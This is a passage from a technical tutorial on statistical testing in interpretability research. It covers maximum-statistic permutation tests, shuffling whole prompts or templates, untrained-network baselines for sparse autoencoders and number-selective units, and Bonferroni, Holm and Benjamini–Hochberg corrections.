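One way to test 16,384 features is to run a separate permutation test on each and apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold equally among the tests. Each feature must then reach p ≤ 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. The smallest p-value that B shuffles can give is 1/(B + 1), so even a perfect feature needs at least 327,679 shuffles to be significant.

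Westfall and Young's 1993 maximum-statistic method needs far fewer shuffles. After each shuffle, the researcher scores all 16,384 features but keeps only the highest score. The researcher then compares the best real score with these highest shuffled scores, so the test accounts for the search across features. This is a single comparison, and 999 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.001.

The same 999 maxima are used for every other feature. A feature's corrected p-value is the number of maxima at least as high as its score, plus one, all divided by 1,000. If the features were independent noise, the maxima would centre on an AUC of about 0.66, and one in 20 would exceed about 0.69. A feature with an AUC of 0.66 would therefore get a p-value of about 0.5, while one with 0.75 would get 0.001.

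*SeqMaestro* (2026), a method for drawing biological hypotheses from models of nucleotide sequences, ranks each feature's activations once and puts the shuffled labels side by side in a matrix. A single matrix multiplication then gives the AUC of every feature in every shuffle. For the running example, this takes about 3.3 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

The method also accounts for correlated features automatically. Each shuffle uses the same labels for every feature and leaves the activations unchanged, so features that rise and fall together in the real data still do so. A feature and its near-copy therefore get high scores by chance in the same shuffles, and taking the maximum counts them once. If the 16,384 features behaved like a tenth as many independent ones, the 5% cutoff would fall from about 0.69 to 0.66, while the Bonferroni cutoff would not change.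 Shuffling the labels separately for each feature would lose this advantage.

In Hemerik's analysis of riboflavin production data, the maximum-statistic method found 74 significant variables, compared with 53 for Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni. Hemerik used the sequential version of the maximum-statistic method, which removes the variables that pass, recomputes the maxima over the rest, and tests those again with the slightly lower cutoff.

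The method can fail because raw scores may not be comparable across features. *GLOW* (2026), which tests regions of brain images, adjusts its scores because the regions with the most freedom to fit the data would otherwise dominate the maximum. With AUC, the features that vary over most prompts dominate. For example, a sparse feature that is on for 20 prompts, all of which have the concept, has an AUC of only 0.60, well below the cutoff of 0.69. Yet the chance that shuffled labels would assign the concept to all 20 is about one in three million. Dividing each feature's distance from 0.5 by the standard deviation of its own shuffled scores corrects the problem. The sparse feature is then 4.7 standard deviations above chance, which passes the new cutoff of about 4.5.

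When some features are real and the researcher wants to know which, the maxima are a fair standard for the remaining noise features only if those features behave the same by chance whichever others are real. This condition is called subset pivotality. It holds when the features are fixed in advance and scored one at a time. *GLOW* builds its regions from the data, so a real effect changes which regions it tests, and the condition failed in trials with strong effects. A search that used the labels to merge or construct features would risk the same failure.

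### Repeating every step that used the labels

Step 3 calls for the same analysis, and that includes every choice the researcher made with the help of the labels. Suppose a researcher tunes a threshold for each feature to maximize accuracy, then reports the best feature. If all 16,384 features are independent noise, the chance of a "significant" result depends on how much of this the shuffles repeat:

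| What the researcher repeats in each shuffle | Chance of p ≤ 0.05 from noise |
|---|---|
| Only the score of the winning feature, at its tuned threshold | about 100% |
| The search over features, with the thresholds tuned on the real labels | about 60% |
| The search and the tuning | at most 5% |

In the first row, the selected feature has an accuracy of about 66% because it was the luckiest of 16,384 features. Shuffling the labels brings its accuracy back to around 50%, so p is 0.001 almost every time. This mistake is easy to make because the researcher has run a real permutation test with the correct formula.

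In the second row, the shuffles include a search, but with only one threshold per feature, whereas the search on the real labels tried up to 201. The best accuracy on shuffled labels is typically about 63%, compared with 66% for the real search, and this three-point difference is enough to produce a false positive most of the time.

A similar omission affected research on whether neural networks become more alike as they grow. Studies often compared two networks layer by layer and reported the similarity of the best-matching pair. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so chance alone gives them a higher best match. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled which inputs in one network went with which in the other, and recorded the highest similarity among all pairs of layers after each shuffle. They also corrected for network width.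 The trend largely disappeared for global measures, such as those that use all the distances between inputs, but survived for measures of which inputs are close neighbours.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the same correction and found that the trend also survives for one global measure, which compares which inputs are linked in a network-wide tree and ignores the lengths of the links. So the disagreement is now about what converges, and neither side relies on the uncorrected maximum.

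If the researcher also tried 30 concepts and reported the best match, every shuffle must search all 30. Each prompt's row of 30 labels should move as a unit, so that concepts that overlap in the real data still overlap in the shuffles.

Choices made by reading are harder to repeat after each shuffle. Suppose a language model read the prompts that most activated a feature and proposed a concept. A valid shuffle would reassign the activations among the prompts, show the language model the new top prompts, and score whatever concept it proposed. This is possible, but the language model has to run again for every shuffle. A person who thought of the concept cannot repeat the process 999 times, and needs to test the concept on fresh prompts instead.

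Steps that never used the labels, such as choosing an autoencoder by its reconstruction error, can stay outside the shuffles.

### Shuffling whole documents and templates

A shuffled labelling is a fair comparison only if, under the null hypothesis, it was as likely as the real one. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Independent prompts from a single source satisfy it, but the prompts in many interpretability data sets are not independent.

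Suppose the 200 prompts come from ten templates, with 20 prompts each, and five of the templates ask for medical advice. One of the medical templates happens to begin "Quick question:", and some feature is on only for those words. This is the sparse feature described above, on for 20 prompts that all have the concept. Shuffling the prompts individually gives it a p-value of about one in three million.

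Whoever wrote the data set made ten choices of wording, not 200. There are 252 ways to pick which five of the ten templates carry the concept label, and half of them include the "Quick question:" template. Shuffling whole templates therefore gives p = 0.5. With ten templates, no feature can get a p-value below 1/252, or about 0.004, and with six templates the limit is 1/20. Writing more prompts from the same templates does not lower these limits.

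Tokens cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose each of the 200 prompts has 50 tokens, and the researcher treats the 10,000 tokens as separate observations. Take a feature that has nothing to do with medicine but responds a little more to informal writing, so that 10% of the variance in its activations lies between prompts. Shuffling tokens spreads each prompt's tokens over both groups, which hides this variance. The true variance of the difference in mean activation between the groups is larger than the shuffles suggest by a factor of

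1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9,

where m is the number of tokens per prompt and ρ is the share of variance between prompts. The true standard deviation is therefore about 2.4 times too large for the test. For one such feature, named in advance, the false positive rate is 25% instead of 5%.

The maximum-statistic method does not correct for this. If all 16,384 features behaved this way, token-level shuffling would set the cutoff at about 4.5 times the standard deviation it estimates, which is only 1.9 times the true one. About 3% of noise features would exceed that cutoff, so roughly 500 would pass a test meant to let any through in only one search in 20.

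The remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole documents, or to reduce each document to one number before scoring, as the running example does by taking the maximum over tokens. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which measures the effects of removing features from language models, similarly bases its standard errors on one contrast per text sequence, so that a long sequence does not count as hundreds of observations.

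When a data set contains matched pairs, such as two versions of each prompt that differ only in the concept, the right shuffle randomly swaps or keeps the labels within each pair. Hemerik traces this idea to Fisher, who in 1935 reanalysed Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants, each with one cross-fertilized and one self-fertilized plant. Fifteen pairs allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to assign the labels. A hundred pairs of prompts allow about 10³⁰, so pairing removes the effect of template wording without reducing the resolution of the p-value.

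### The largest difference among 32,000 features

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) applied the maximum-statistic method to autoencoder features while studying how small chat models answer open-ended questions about themselves. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as requests for recipes, and collected 100 answers to each.

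They then sorted the answers into pools. Pool A held the 1,633 introspective answers that contained at least one of eight words, including "consciousness" and "existence". Pool C held 1,994 practical answers that contained none of them. The remaining introspective answers formed a third pool. For each of about 32,000 features, they averaged the feature's activation over each answer, then took the difference between the means of pools A and C.

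With the original labels, the largest difference over all features was 31.55. Each of 200 shuffles divided the answers at random into pools of the original sizes. The largest difference in each shuffle averaged 1.43, and 95% of these maxima fell between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached 31.55, so p = 1/201, just under 0.005.

The feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen went on to study most closely did not have the largest difference. It came first in a ranking that also used the third pool. Its raw difference of 11.87 is still far above nearly all of the shuffled maxima, so the test supports an association for this feature too.

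The test's weakness is that it shuffled individual answers instead of whole prompts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge that the hundred answers to one prompt are not independent, and they widen some of their other confidence intervals to allow for this. In the worst case, where all the answers to a prompt have identical activations, shuffling whole prompts would make the differences nearly ten times as variable. The shuffled maxima would then average about 14 and range up to about 32, as high as the real result. Real answers to one prompt vary, so the result would probably survive. Forty prompts allow more than 100 billion labellings, so a prompt-level test was feasible and would have settled the question.

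### What a rejected null hypothesis shows

Rejecting the null hypothesis in that study shows that some feature's activation differs between the two pools. The pools differ in topic, format and, by construction, vocabulary, so it would have been surprising if no feature had differed. A feature for the word "consciousness", for first-person prose or for the absence of numbered steps would produce the result.

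In the running example, too, shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the concept and everything that accompanies it. A feature that tracks only prompt length can therefore score higher with the real labels than with any of the 999 shuffled sets. A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but length, wording or topic could still explain the result.

Researchers can rule out some confounds by restricting the shuffles. If they exchange labels only among prompts of similar length, every shuffled labelling keeps the real relation between length and concept. A feature that tracks only length then scores about as well in the shuffles as in the real data, so its score is no longer statistically significant. This works only for properties that researchers have identified and measured.

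Shuffling the labels cannot show that training produced the association between the neuron and the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some effects are large compared with chance but not compared with those in a network with random weights.

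## Comparing with untrained networks and random features

Suppose a feature in the running example is on whenever a prompt contains the word "doctor", and 60 of the 100 medical prompts and 2 of the 100 others contain it. Its AUC is 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.02)/2 = 0.79, well above the shuffled cutoff of 0.69. But a network with random weights also turns "doctor" into a distinct pattern of activations, and a unit in that network could respond to the word just as well. Both units would pass the permutation test. To claim that training produced the response, the researcher has to compare the trained network with an untrained one, using the same labels.

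### What each baseline randomises

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025 that its authors later revised, argues that researchers should test their findings against "computational nulls". These are altered versions of the network that keep its architecture but lack the mechanism in question. Brain researchers cannot build an untrained copy of a patient, whereas interpretability researchers can build as many untrained networks as they like. The paper lists several kinds of null and asks researchers to report which one they used, because each answers a different question. The table includes most of these, along with two from other studies: noise embeddings and partly random autoencoders. (A network's embeddings are the vectors that stand for the tokens before the first layer.)

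| Baseline | What the researcher randomises | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The labels | Is the score better than luck? |
| Random weights | Every weight in the network | Did training the network matter? |
| Random blocks | Every layer above the trained embeddings | Did the later layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Early checkpoint | Nothing, but training stops early | When did the response appear? |
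| Noise embeddings | Each token's vector, afresh at every occurrence | Would the method find something in any input at all? |
| Random directions | The directions that count as units | Is the unit better than one picked blindly? |
| Partly random autoencoder | Some of the autoencoder's weights | Did training the autoencoder matter? |

As with shuffled labels, the whole search has to run again on every baseline. A fair test compares the best feature in the trained network with the best feature in each untrained one. Feature numbers don't correspond across networks, so comparing feature 4,217 in the trained network with feature 4,217 in an untrained one would be arbitrary. The permutation formula then gives the p-value, with random networks in place of shuffles, so 19 random networks are enough to reach p = 0.05.

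A baseline that can test one kind of claim may be unable to test another. Randomly rotating a layer's activations mixes the neurons together without losing any information. A linear probe can give the neurons any weights, so it can do equally well before and after the rotation, which makes rotation useless for testing a claim about a probe. Rotation is a good test of a claim about a single neuron, because it shows how well the best of as many arbitrary mixtures as there are neurons would score.

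### Probes on randomised language models

The "sentiment" units that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found in an untrained network would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper also reports three experiments, each comparing probes on a trained model with probes on 100 randomised copies, to look for results that were easily better than chance but no better than those from a random network.

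The first experiment used BERT, an early language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, the experimenters averaged the activations over a sentence's tokens and trained a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive. They tested each probe on new sentences. The probes on trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not significantly beat the probes on the random networks at any layer. With the usual 5% threshold, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer.

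The likely reason is that a random network still gives every word its own vector. The average of these vectors is a rough record of which words the sentence contains, and a probe can learn from it that "awful" goes with bad reviews. But trained BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that training contributed nothing.

In the second experiment, the probes predicted each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. They did better than always guessing the most common answer, but only probes on the middle layers of trained BERT did better than probes on the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

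The third experiment used Pythia-160M, a small language model, and trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were random. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, compared with 38% after the activations had passed through all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random copies. The difference is therefore very reliable, but it is small because most of what the probe used was already in the embeddings. Since the embeddings were also trained, this experiment shows what the later layers added, not what training added overall.

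The paper warns against concluding from a tie with a random network that the other layers of BERT lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A tie only removes the evidence that training put the information there. The paper recommends reporting by how much the trained network outperforms the random ones. It also suggests trying a target that a linear probe cannot read off the tokens. In the running example, this could mean medical prompts without medical vocabulary ("my chest feels tight when I climb stairs") and non-medical prompts with it, such as questions about *Doctor Who*.

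Researchers who report the best of several layers should compare it with the best layer of each random network, as in the maximum-statistic method. A Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers would require p ≤ 0.0042, which no layer could reach with only 100 random networks.

The paper considers beating a random network "a low bar". It argues more broadly that any explanation of a network is an estimate from limited data, so researchers should report how uncertain it is and whether the data could single out that explanation. In a small example, two units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Either unit alone reproduces the network's output perfectly, so more data from normal runs can't show which one is the mechanism. Forcing each unit on separately while the input is off turns the output on each time, which shows that both are part of the mechanism. Comparing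 with random networks doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it lies in the trained network itself.

### Explanation scores on random transformers

An autoencoder can have too many features for people to describe by hand, so researchers often ask a language model to write the descriptions, then measure how well those descriptions predict when each feature is active. Researchers commonly cite a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found something meaningful.

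Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this argument on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the layers of each model and of three untrained versions of it. The first version had random numbers in every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The second was the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they fed the trained model noise embeddings, which gave the same word a different vector each time it appeared.

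Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. In the main test, a language model read each description along with texts in which some tokens were marked, and judged whether the marked tokens activate the feature. For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance.

The control shows that an untrained transformer can produce features that a language model can describe, but only if each token has the same vector every time it appears. A feature that is active only on the token "doctor" is very easy to describe, and the description will predict its activations almost perfectly.

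Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked more abstract properties. In the random models, features at every depth responded mainly to one or a few tokens. Spread measures abstraction only indirectly, since the noise control had a wide spread too. But together with the explanation scores, this result suggests that the trained features differed from the random ones in a way the scores did not reflect.

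Random features did not always match trained ones. In the smallest Pythia models the random versions scored noticeably lower, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of networks that model chess games, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that text is different because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so a feature for one rare token looks like a concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. A random baseline is therefore hardest to beat when the concept has its own vocabulary.

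There is a reasonable defence of the features found in random networks, and Heap and colleagues raise it themselves. Words are real properties of the input, and an autoencoder that finds them in a random network may be describing that network correctly. Suppose the activations entering a layer are

x = D·z + noise,

where z is a long list of properties, most of them absent from any given token, and D assigns each property a direction. Multiplying by random weights W gives

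W·x = (W·D)·z + W·noise.

The same properties remain, but along new directions, and an autoencoder can still search for them. A random layer can therefore pass on the structure of language without having learned anything about it.

This explanation supports the claim that such a feature is associated with a word, but it implies that training the network was not needed to produce the association. It also may not account for all of the apparent structure. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed structured data and pure Gaussian noise through small random networks with a nonlinear step. Beforehand, the structured data was much easier for an autoencoder to represent sparsely than the noise was, but afterwards the two were almost equal. So random layers seem to create some apparent structure themselves. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers, and they don't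 claim that autoencoders learn no more from trained models than from random ones.

### Random directions in a trained network

A different baseline keeps the trained network and replaces the learned features with random directions. This baseline is often harder to beat than shuffled labels, because a random direction in a trained network can have a real association with the concept.

A calculation shows how strong this association can be. Suppose the activations vary equally in 100 independent directions, and asking for medical advice shifts them by four standard deviations along some fixed line. A unit that pointed exactly along the line would have an AUC of Φ(4/√2) = 0.998, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A unit at an angle θ to the line picks up only part of the shift, and its AUC is

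Φ(4·cos θ/√2).

For a random direction, cos θ is typically about 0.1. But among 16,384 random directions the largest value is about 0.385, which gives an AUC of 0.86. This is that direction's true AUC, so it would pass any label-shuffle test and replicate on fresh prompts. It scores well only because one of the many random directions happened to point roughly the right way. A learned feature with an AUC of 0.86 would be no better than the best of these random ones.

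Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so the size of this effect has to be measured. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured something close to it by training autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions:

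- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and stay fixed, and only the encoder learns what to do with them.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, each feature responds to a random pattern of activation, and training can change only its threshold and its direction in the decoder.

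These are results for one type of autoencoder with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and averaged over three training runs:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy from the best single feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

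The third column is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one feature to predict a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, the experimenters replaced some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checked whether the model's answers now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken in Paris.

Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 for prediction from one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures use the best baseline for each measure. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither matched the trained autoencoder on both measures. Choosing the best of several baselines after seeing the results is also a form of selection, and it favours the baselines.

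Their own significance tests are less favourable to the baselines. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at predicting concepts from one feature in 21 of 30, and at causal editing in 20 of 30. Each test used only three training runs per autoencoder, so there may well be real differences in the remaining comparisons that the tests were too weak to detect.

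Some of the close results also come from tests in which trained autoencoders scored barely higher than an edit that does nothing would. The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing should fail the first and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5. In the later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, fully trained autoencoders scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and one baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. A baseline score close to the trained autoencoder's is therefore little evidence that the baseline can edit facts.

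The soft-frozen decoder is also less restricted than it sounds, which leaves this baseline room to learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting direction lying close enough to a given target is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, and conclude that these features cannot have aligned with real ones. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so each soft-frozen feature can align with a concept about 29 times more closely than a random direction usually would. Its encoder is unrestricted.

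The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for a claim that a unit encodes a concept, because it is the only one in which the pattern that activates the unit is random. It was the weakest of the three at predicting concepts from one feature, scoring 0.14 above guessing, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.22 above. About 30% of its features had explanation scores above 0.7, whereas the average for trained features was 0.90. Training the encoder therefore improves the features. But searching through tens of thousands of essentially arbitrary features still produced more than 60% of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing, which readers can't see if a report gives only the trained feature's accuracy.

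Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, while the fourth recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, the first three recovered 7% to 9% and the fourth 43%, and all four recovered mainly the most common directions.

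Each of these autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. At that rate, training autoencoders on 19 random networks for the running example would take around 230 hours. Most laboratories could manage that, but shuffling labels takes only a few seconds.

### Number neurons in an image network

The best-known dispute over an untrained baseline is about whether image networks have neurons for number. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a network to recognize objects in 1.2 million photographs, then showed it 336 pictures of dots. The pictures covered 16 different numbers from 1 to 30 and came in three sets, with seven pictures of each number in each set. The dots were about the same size in the first set, had the same total area and density whatever their number in the second, and varied in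 shape within a fixed outline in the third.

For each of the 37,632 units in the last layer before the classifier, they ran a two-way analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than the variation within groups would produce. A unit counted as number-selective if it met two conditions:

1. Its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01).
2. Its response did not differ significantly between the three sets, and the effect of number did not differ significantly between sets.

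Nasr and colleagues found 3,601 such units, or 9.6%. Each responded most strongly to a preferred number and gradually less to numbers further from it, much like neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex. They concluded that number selectivity can emerge as a by-product of exposure to natural images. They did not report a comparison with an untrained network.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, found that 12.8% of units were number-selective in the same network with random weights, more than in the trained one. When they repeated the test on the trained network with more pictures, the share of selective units fell to about 2% with 20 pictures per combination and to zero with 80. They attributed the original result to having too few pictures for so many units, and concluded that the network had no number sense.

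The untrained result is a serious problem for the claim that exposure to natural images produced the units. But testing too many units on too few pictures doesn't explain how many units Nasr and colleagues found. If no unit responded to anything in the pictures, about 1% of the layer, or 376 units, would still have p < 0.01 for number. Nasr and colleagues found roughly ten times as many, 9.6% of the layer. Correlation between units doesn't explain the difference either. The layer consists of 768 filters, each applied at 49 positions. Even if all 49 units of each filter always passed or failed together, 9.6% would be about 24 standard deviations above the chance rate.

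The fall to zero also rules out pure noise. A correct test has the same false positive rate however many pictures it uses, so about 1% of noise units would still have passed with 80 pictures per combination. Nearly every unit must therefore have been responding to something in the pictures that the test could detect with enough of them.

The second condition explains this better, because it requires that a unit show no significant effect, which is most likely with little data. Suppose a unit responds strongly to number and slightly to the picture set, so that the variance between the averages of the three sets is 2% of the variance among pictures of the same kind. The table shows how often the test would miss the effect of the set, next to the share of units that passed in the trained network.

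| Pictures per combination | Total pictures | Chance of missing the set effect | Number-selective units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 60% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 960 | 7% | about 2% |
| 80 | 3,840 | practically 0 | 0 |

If all the units that passed were like this one, the share would fall from 9.6% to about 1.1% and then to zero, which is close to what happened. So the original units probably responded to number, or to something that varies with it, but they also responded to the dots' appearance. The set of pictures was too small to reveal this second response. Correcting for 37,632 comparisons would not have revealed it either, because that makes only the first condition stricter.

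Units can meet the second condition even with more data, although hardly any unit ignores appearance completely. Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to name the number of dots, and about 60% of its units still passed with 100 pictures per combination. However, that network had learned from the same three sets of pictures, so training had rewarded it for ignoring exactly the differences that the test measures. When Zhang and Wu made the dots 50% more variable in size, the network's accuracy dropped from 95.6% to 64.2%.

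Nasr and colleagues also presented tuning curves, which they made by grouping units by preferred number and averaging their responses. This method guarantees a peak at the preferred number even for noise, because the same pictures determined both the grouping and the curve. It doesn't guarantee a gradual decline on either side of the peak, so that decline is some evidence of a real response to number. But Zhang and Wu found similar curves in untrained networks, so the curves are not evidence that the networks learned this response.

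The other was a matching task, in which a small additional network learned to judge from the selective units whether two pictures had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time on new pictures. This is good evidence that the units carry information about number, since noise units could not have done it. But showing that training the main network had helped would require running the same task on the untrained network's units.

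Other researchers have treated the units in untrained networks as the main discovery. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, scrambled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet and still found units tuned to particular numbers. They were interested in how newborn animals can estimate number with little chance to learn. A summary by KAIST, the Korean university where they work, explains that number tuning can arise when a unit combines inputs that increase with the number of dots and inputs that decrease with it, and random wiring supplies both. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* similarly interprets the untrained units as a sign of an innate mechanism that depends on the network's structure.

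On this view, as on Zhang and Wu's, units can pass the test without training. The two views differ on whether those units are tuned to number or are an artefact of small samples. Since 12.8% is far more than the 1% that noise would produce, the untrained units must respond to something about the pictures. Whether they respond to number itself depends on how much their responses change with the size, density and shape of the dots.

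*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a later paper from the laboratory behind the original study, also reports many number-selective units in its own network before training. A third of them preferred pictures with no dots. The preferred numbers in the untrained network were concentrated at the two ends of the range, as would happen if units simply responded more, or less, as dots were added. The trained network had more units that peaked in between, and its units' average responses varied less. This suggests that training changed the form of the response, although many units were already number-selective before it. The trained network showed the same tendency, since 1,243 of the original 3,601 units, or 35%, preferred either 1 or 30.

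Counting the units that pass a significance test is a poor way to compare the trained and untrained networks, because the count depends heavily on how many pictures are used. A better comparison would estimate how much of each unit's variance comes from number and how much from the picture set, and set in advance the largest picture-set effect that a "number unit" may have. More pictures would then make the estimates more precise without making the definition stricter, and the same standard could apply to both networks.

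## Controlling errors across thousands of units

If all 16,384 features in the running example were noise and a researcher tested each one at the 5% level, about 819 would come out significant. The maximum-statistic permutation test would usually remove all of them, because it compares every feature with the best score any feature gets when the labels are shuffled. This strict test suits a claim about one feature. A researcher who wants a list of candidates for further work may prefer to accept a few false ones to find more real ones.

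### A single claim or a list of candidates

Suppose a procedure selects R features, of which V are noise. The familywise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, with V/R set to 0 when the procedure selects nothing. If every feature is noise, V/R is 1 whenever the procedure selects anything, so the two rates are equal. They differ when some features are real, because one false discovery among 100 selected features makes V/R only 0.01 but still counts as a familywise error.

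The claim "feature 4,217 encodes requests for medical advice" is wrong if that feature is noise, so a researcher who found it by searching should control the familywise error rate. For a list of 200 features that researchers will retest on new prompts, controlling the false discovery rate makes more sense, since ten false entries waste some effort but leave the list useful.

An FDR guarantee applies to a list as a whole, not to each feature on it. Suppose a researcher searches a list with an FDR of 10% and writes a paper about the one feature that seems to track deception. The chance that this feature is noise could be far above 10%, because the false entries may be concentrated among the surprising features.

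The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests, is the simplest way to control the familywise error rate. In the running example it requires an AUC of about 0.685. The chance of at least one false discovery cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the correction is valid no matter how the features are correlated. Holm's refinement compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/16,384, the next with 0.05/16,383, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It never selects fewer features than Bonferroni, but the gain here is tiny because the threshold rises by only 0.6% after 100 discoveries.

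In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) applied Holm's method to 24,576 autoencoder features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Anna gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Tom". It failed on 61 of 300 prompts, and 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi preferred Holm's method to FDR control because they planned to interpret each significant feature by hand.

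The feature with the largest difference had the label "cryptographic keys". It was almost inactive except on the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those, compared with 19 of the other 255. So the feature was responding to a word that happened to coincide with failure. The correction worked as intended, since the association is far too strong to be chance across 300 independent prompts. But the prompts used only eight objects, so a feature that responds to one object has a one in eight chance of responding to the object with the most failures, whatever the p-value calculated from individual prompts. The ten features with the largest differences had very similar effect sizes, as would happen if most of them were responding to the same 45 prompts.

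### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure controls the FDR at a level q that the researcher chooses. With m features:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i the limit i × q/m.
3. Find the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Select the features at that rank and all smaller ranks.

The table applies this to ten invented features with q = 0.1. The last column is for a stricter variant, Benjamini–Yekutieli.

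| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Within the limit? | Selected? | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes | 0.0034 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | 0.0068 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes | 0.0102 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | No | Yes | 0.0137 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes | 0.0171 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | No | No | 0.0205 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.07 | No | No | 0.0239 |
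| 8 | 0.52 | 0.08 | No | No | 0.0273 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.09 | No | No | 0.0307 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | No | No | 0.0341 |

The fourth feature's p-value exceeds its limit, but the procedure still selects that feature because the fifth feature's p-value is within its limit. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would select only the first two features.

The limits come from an estimate of the share of selected features that are false. If a researcher selects every feature with a p-value of at most t, at most about m × t noise features should be selected. Dividing m × t by the total number selected gives the estimate. At t = 0.046 it is 10 × 0.046/5 = 0.092, which is below 0.1. At the sixth p-value it is 10 × 0.21/6 = 0.35, which is well above 0.1. The procedure picks the largest cutoff for which the estimate stays within q.

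The cutoff therefore depends on how many other features are real, and a researcher can exploit this. Suppose that 1,000 of the 16,384 features respond to words that obviously differ between the two sets of prompts. With q = 0.05, selecting them raises the p-value limit to about 0.003, so any other feature needs an AUC of only about 0.61 to be selected. About 50 noise features should pass. They make up only 5% of the list but could be most of the features that anyone finds interesting.

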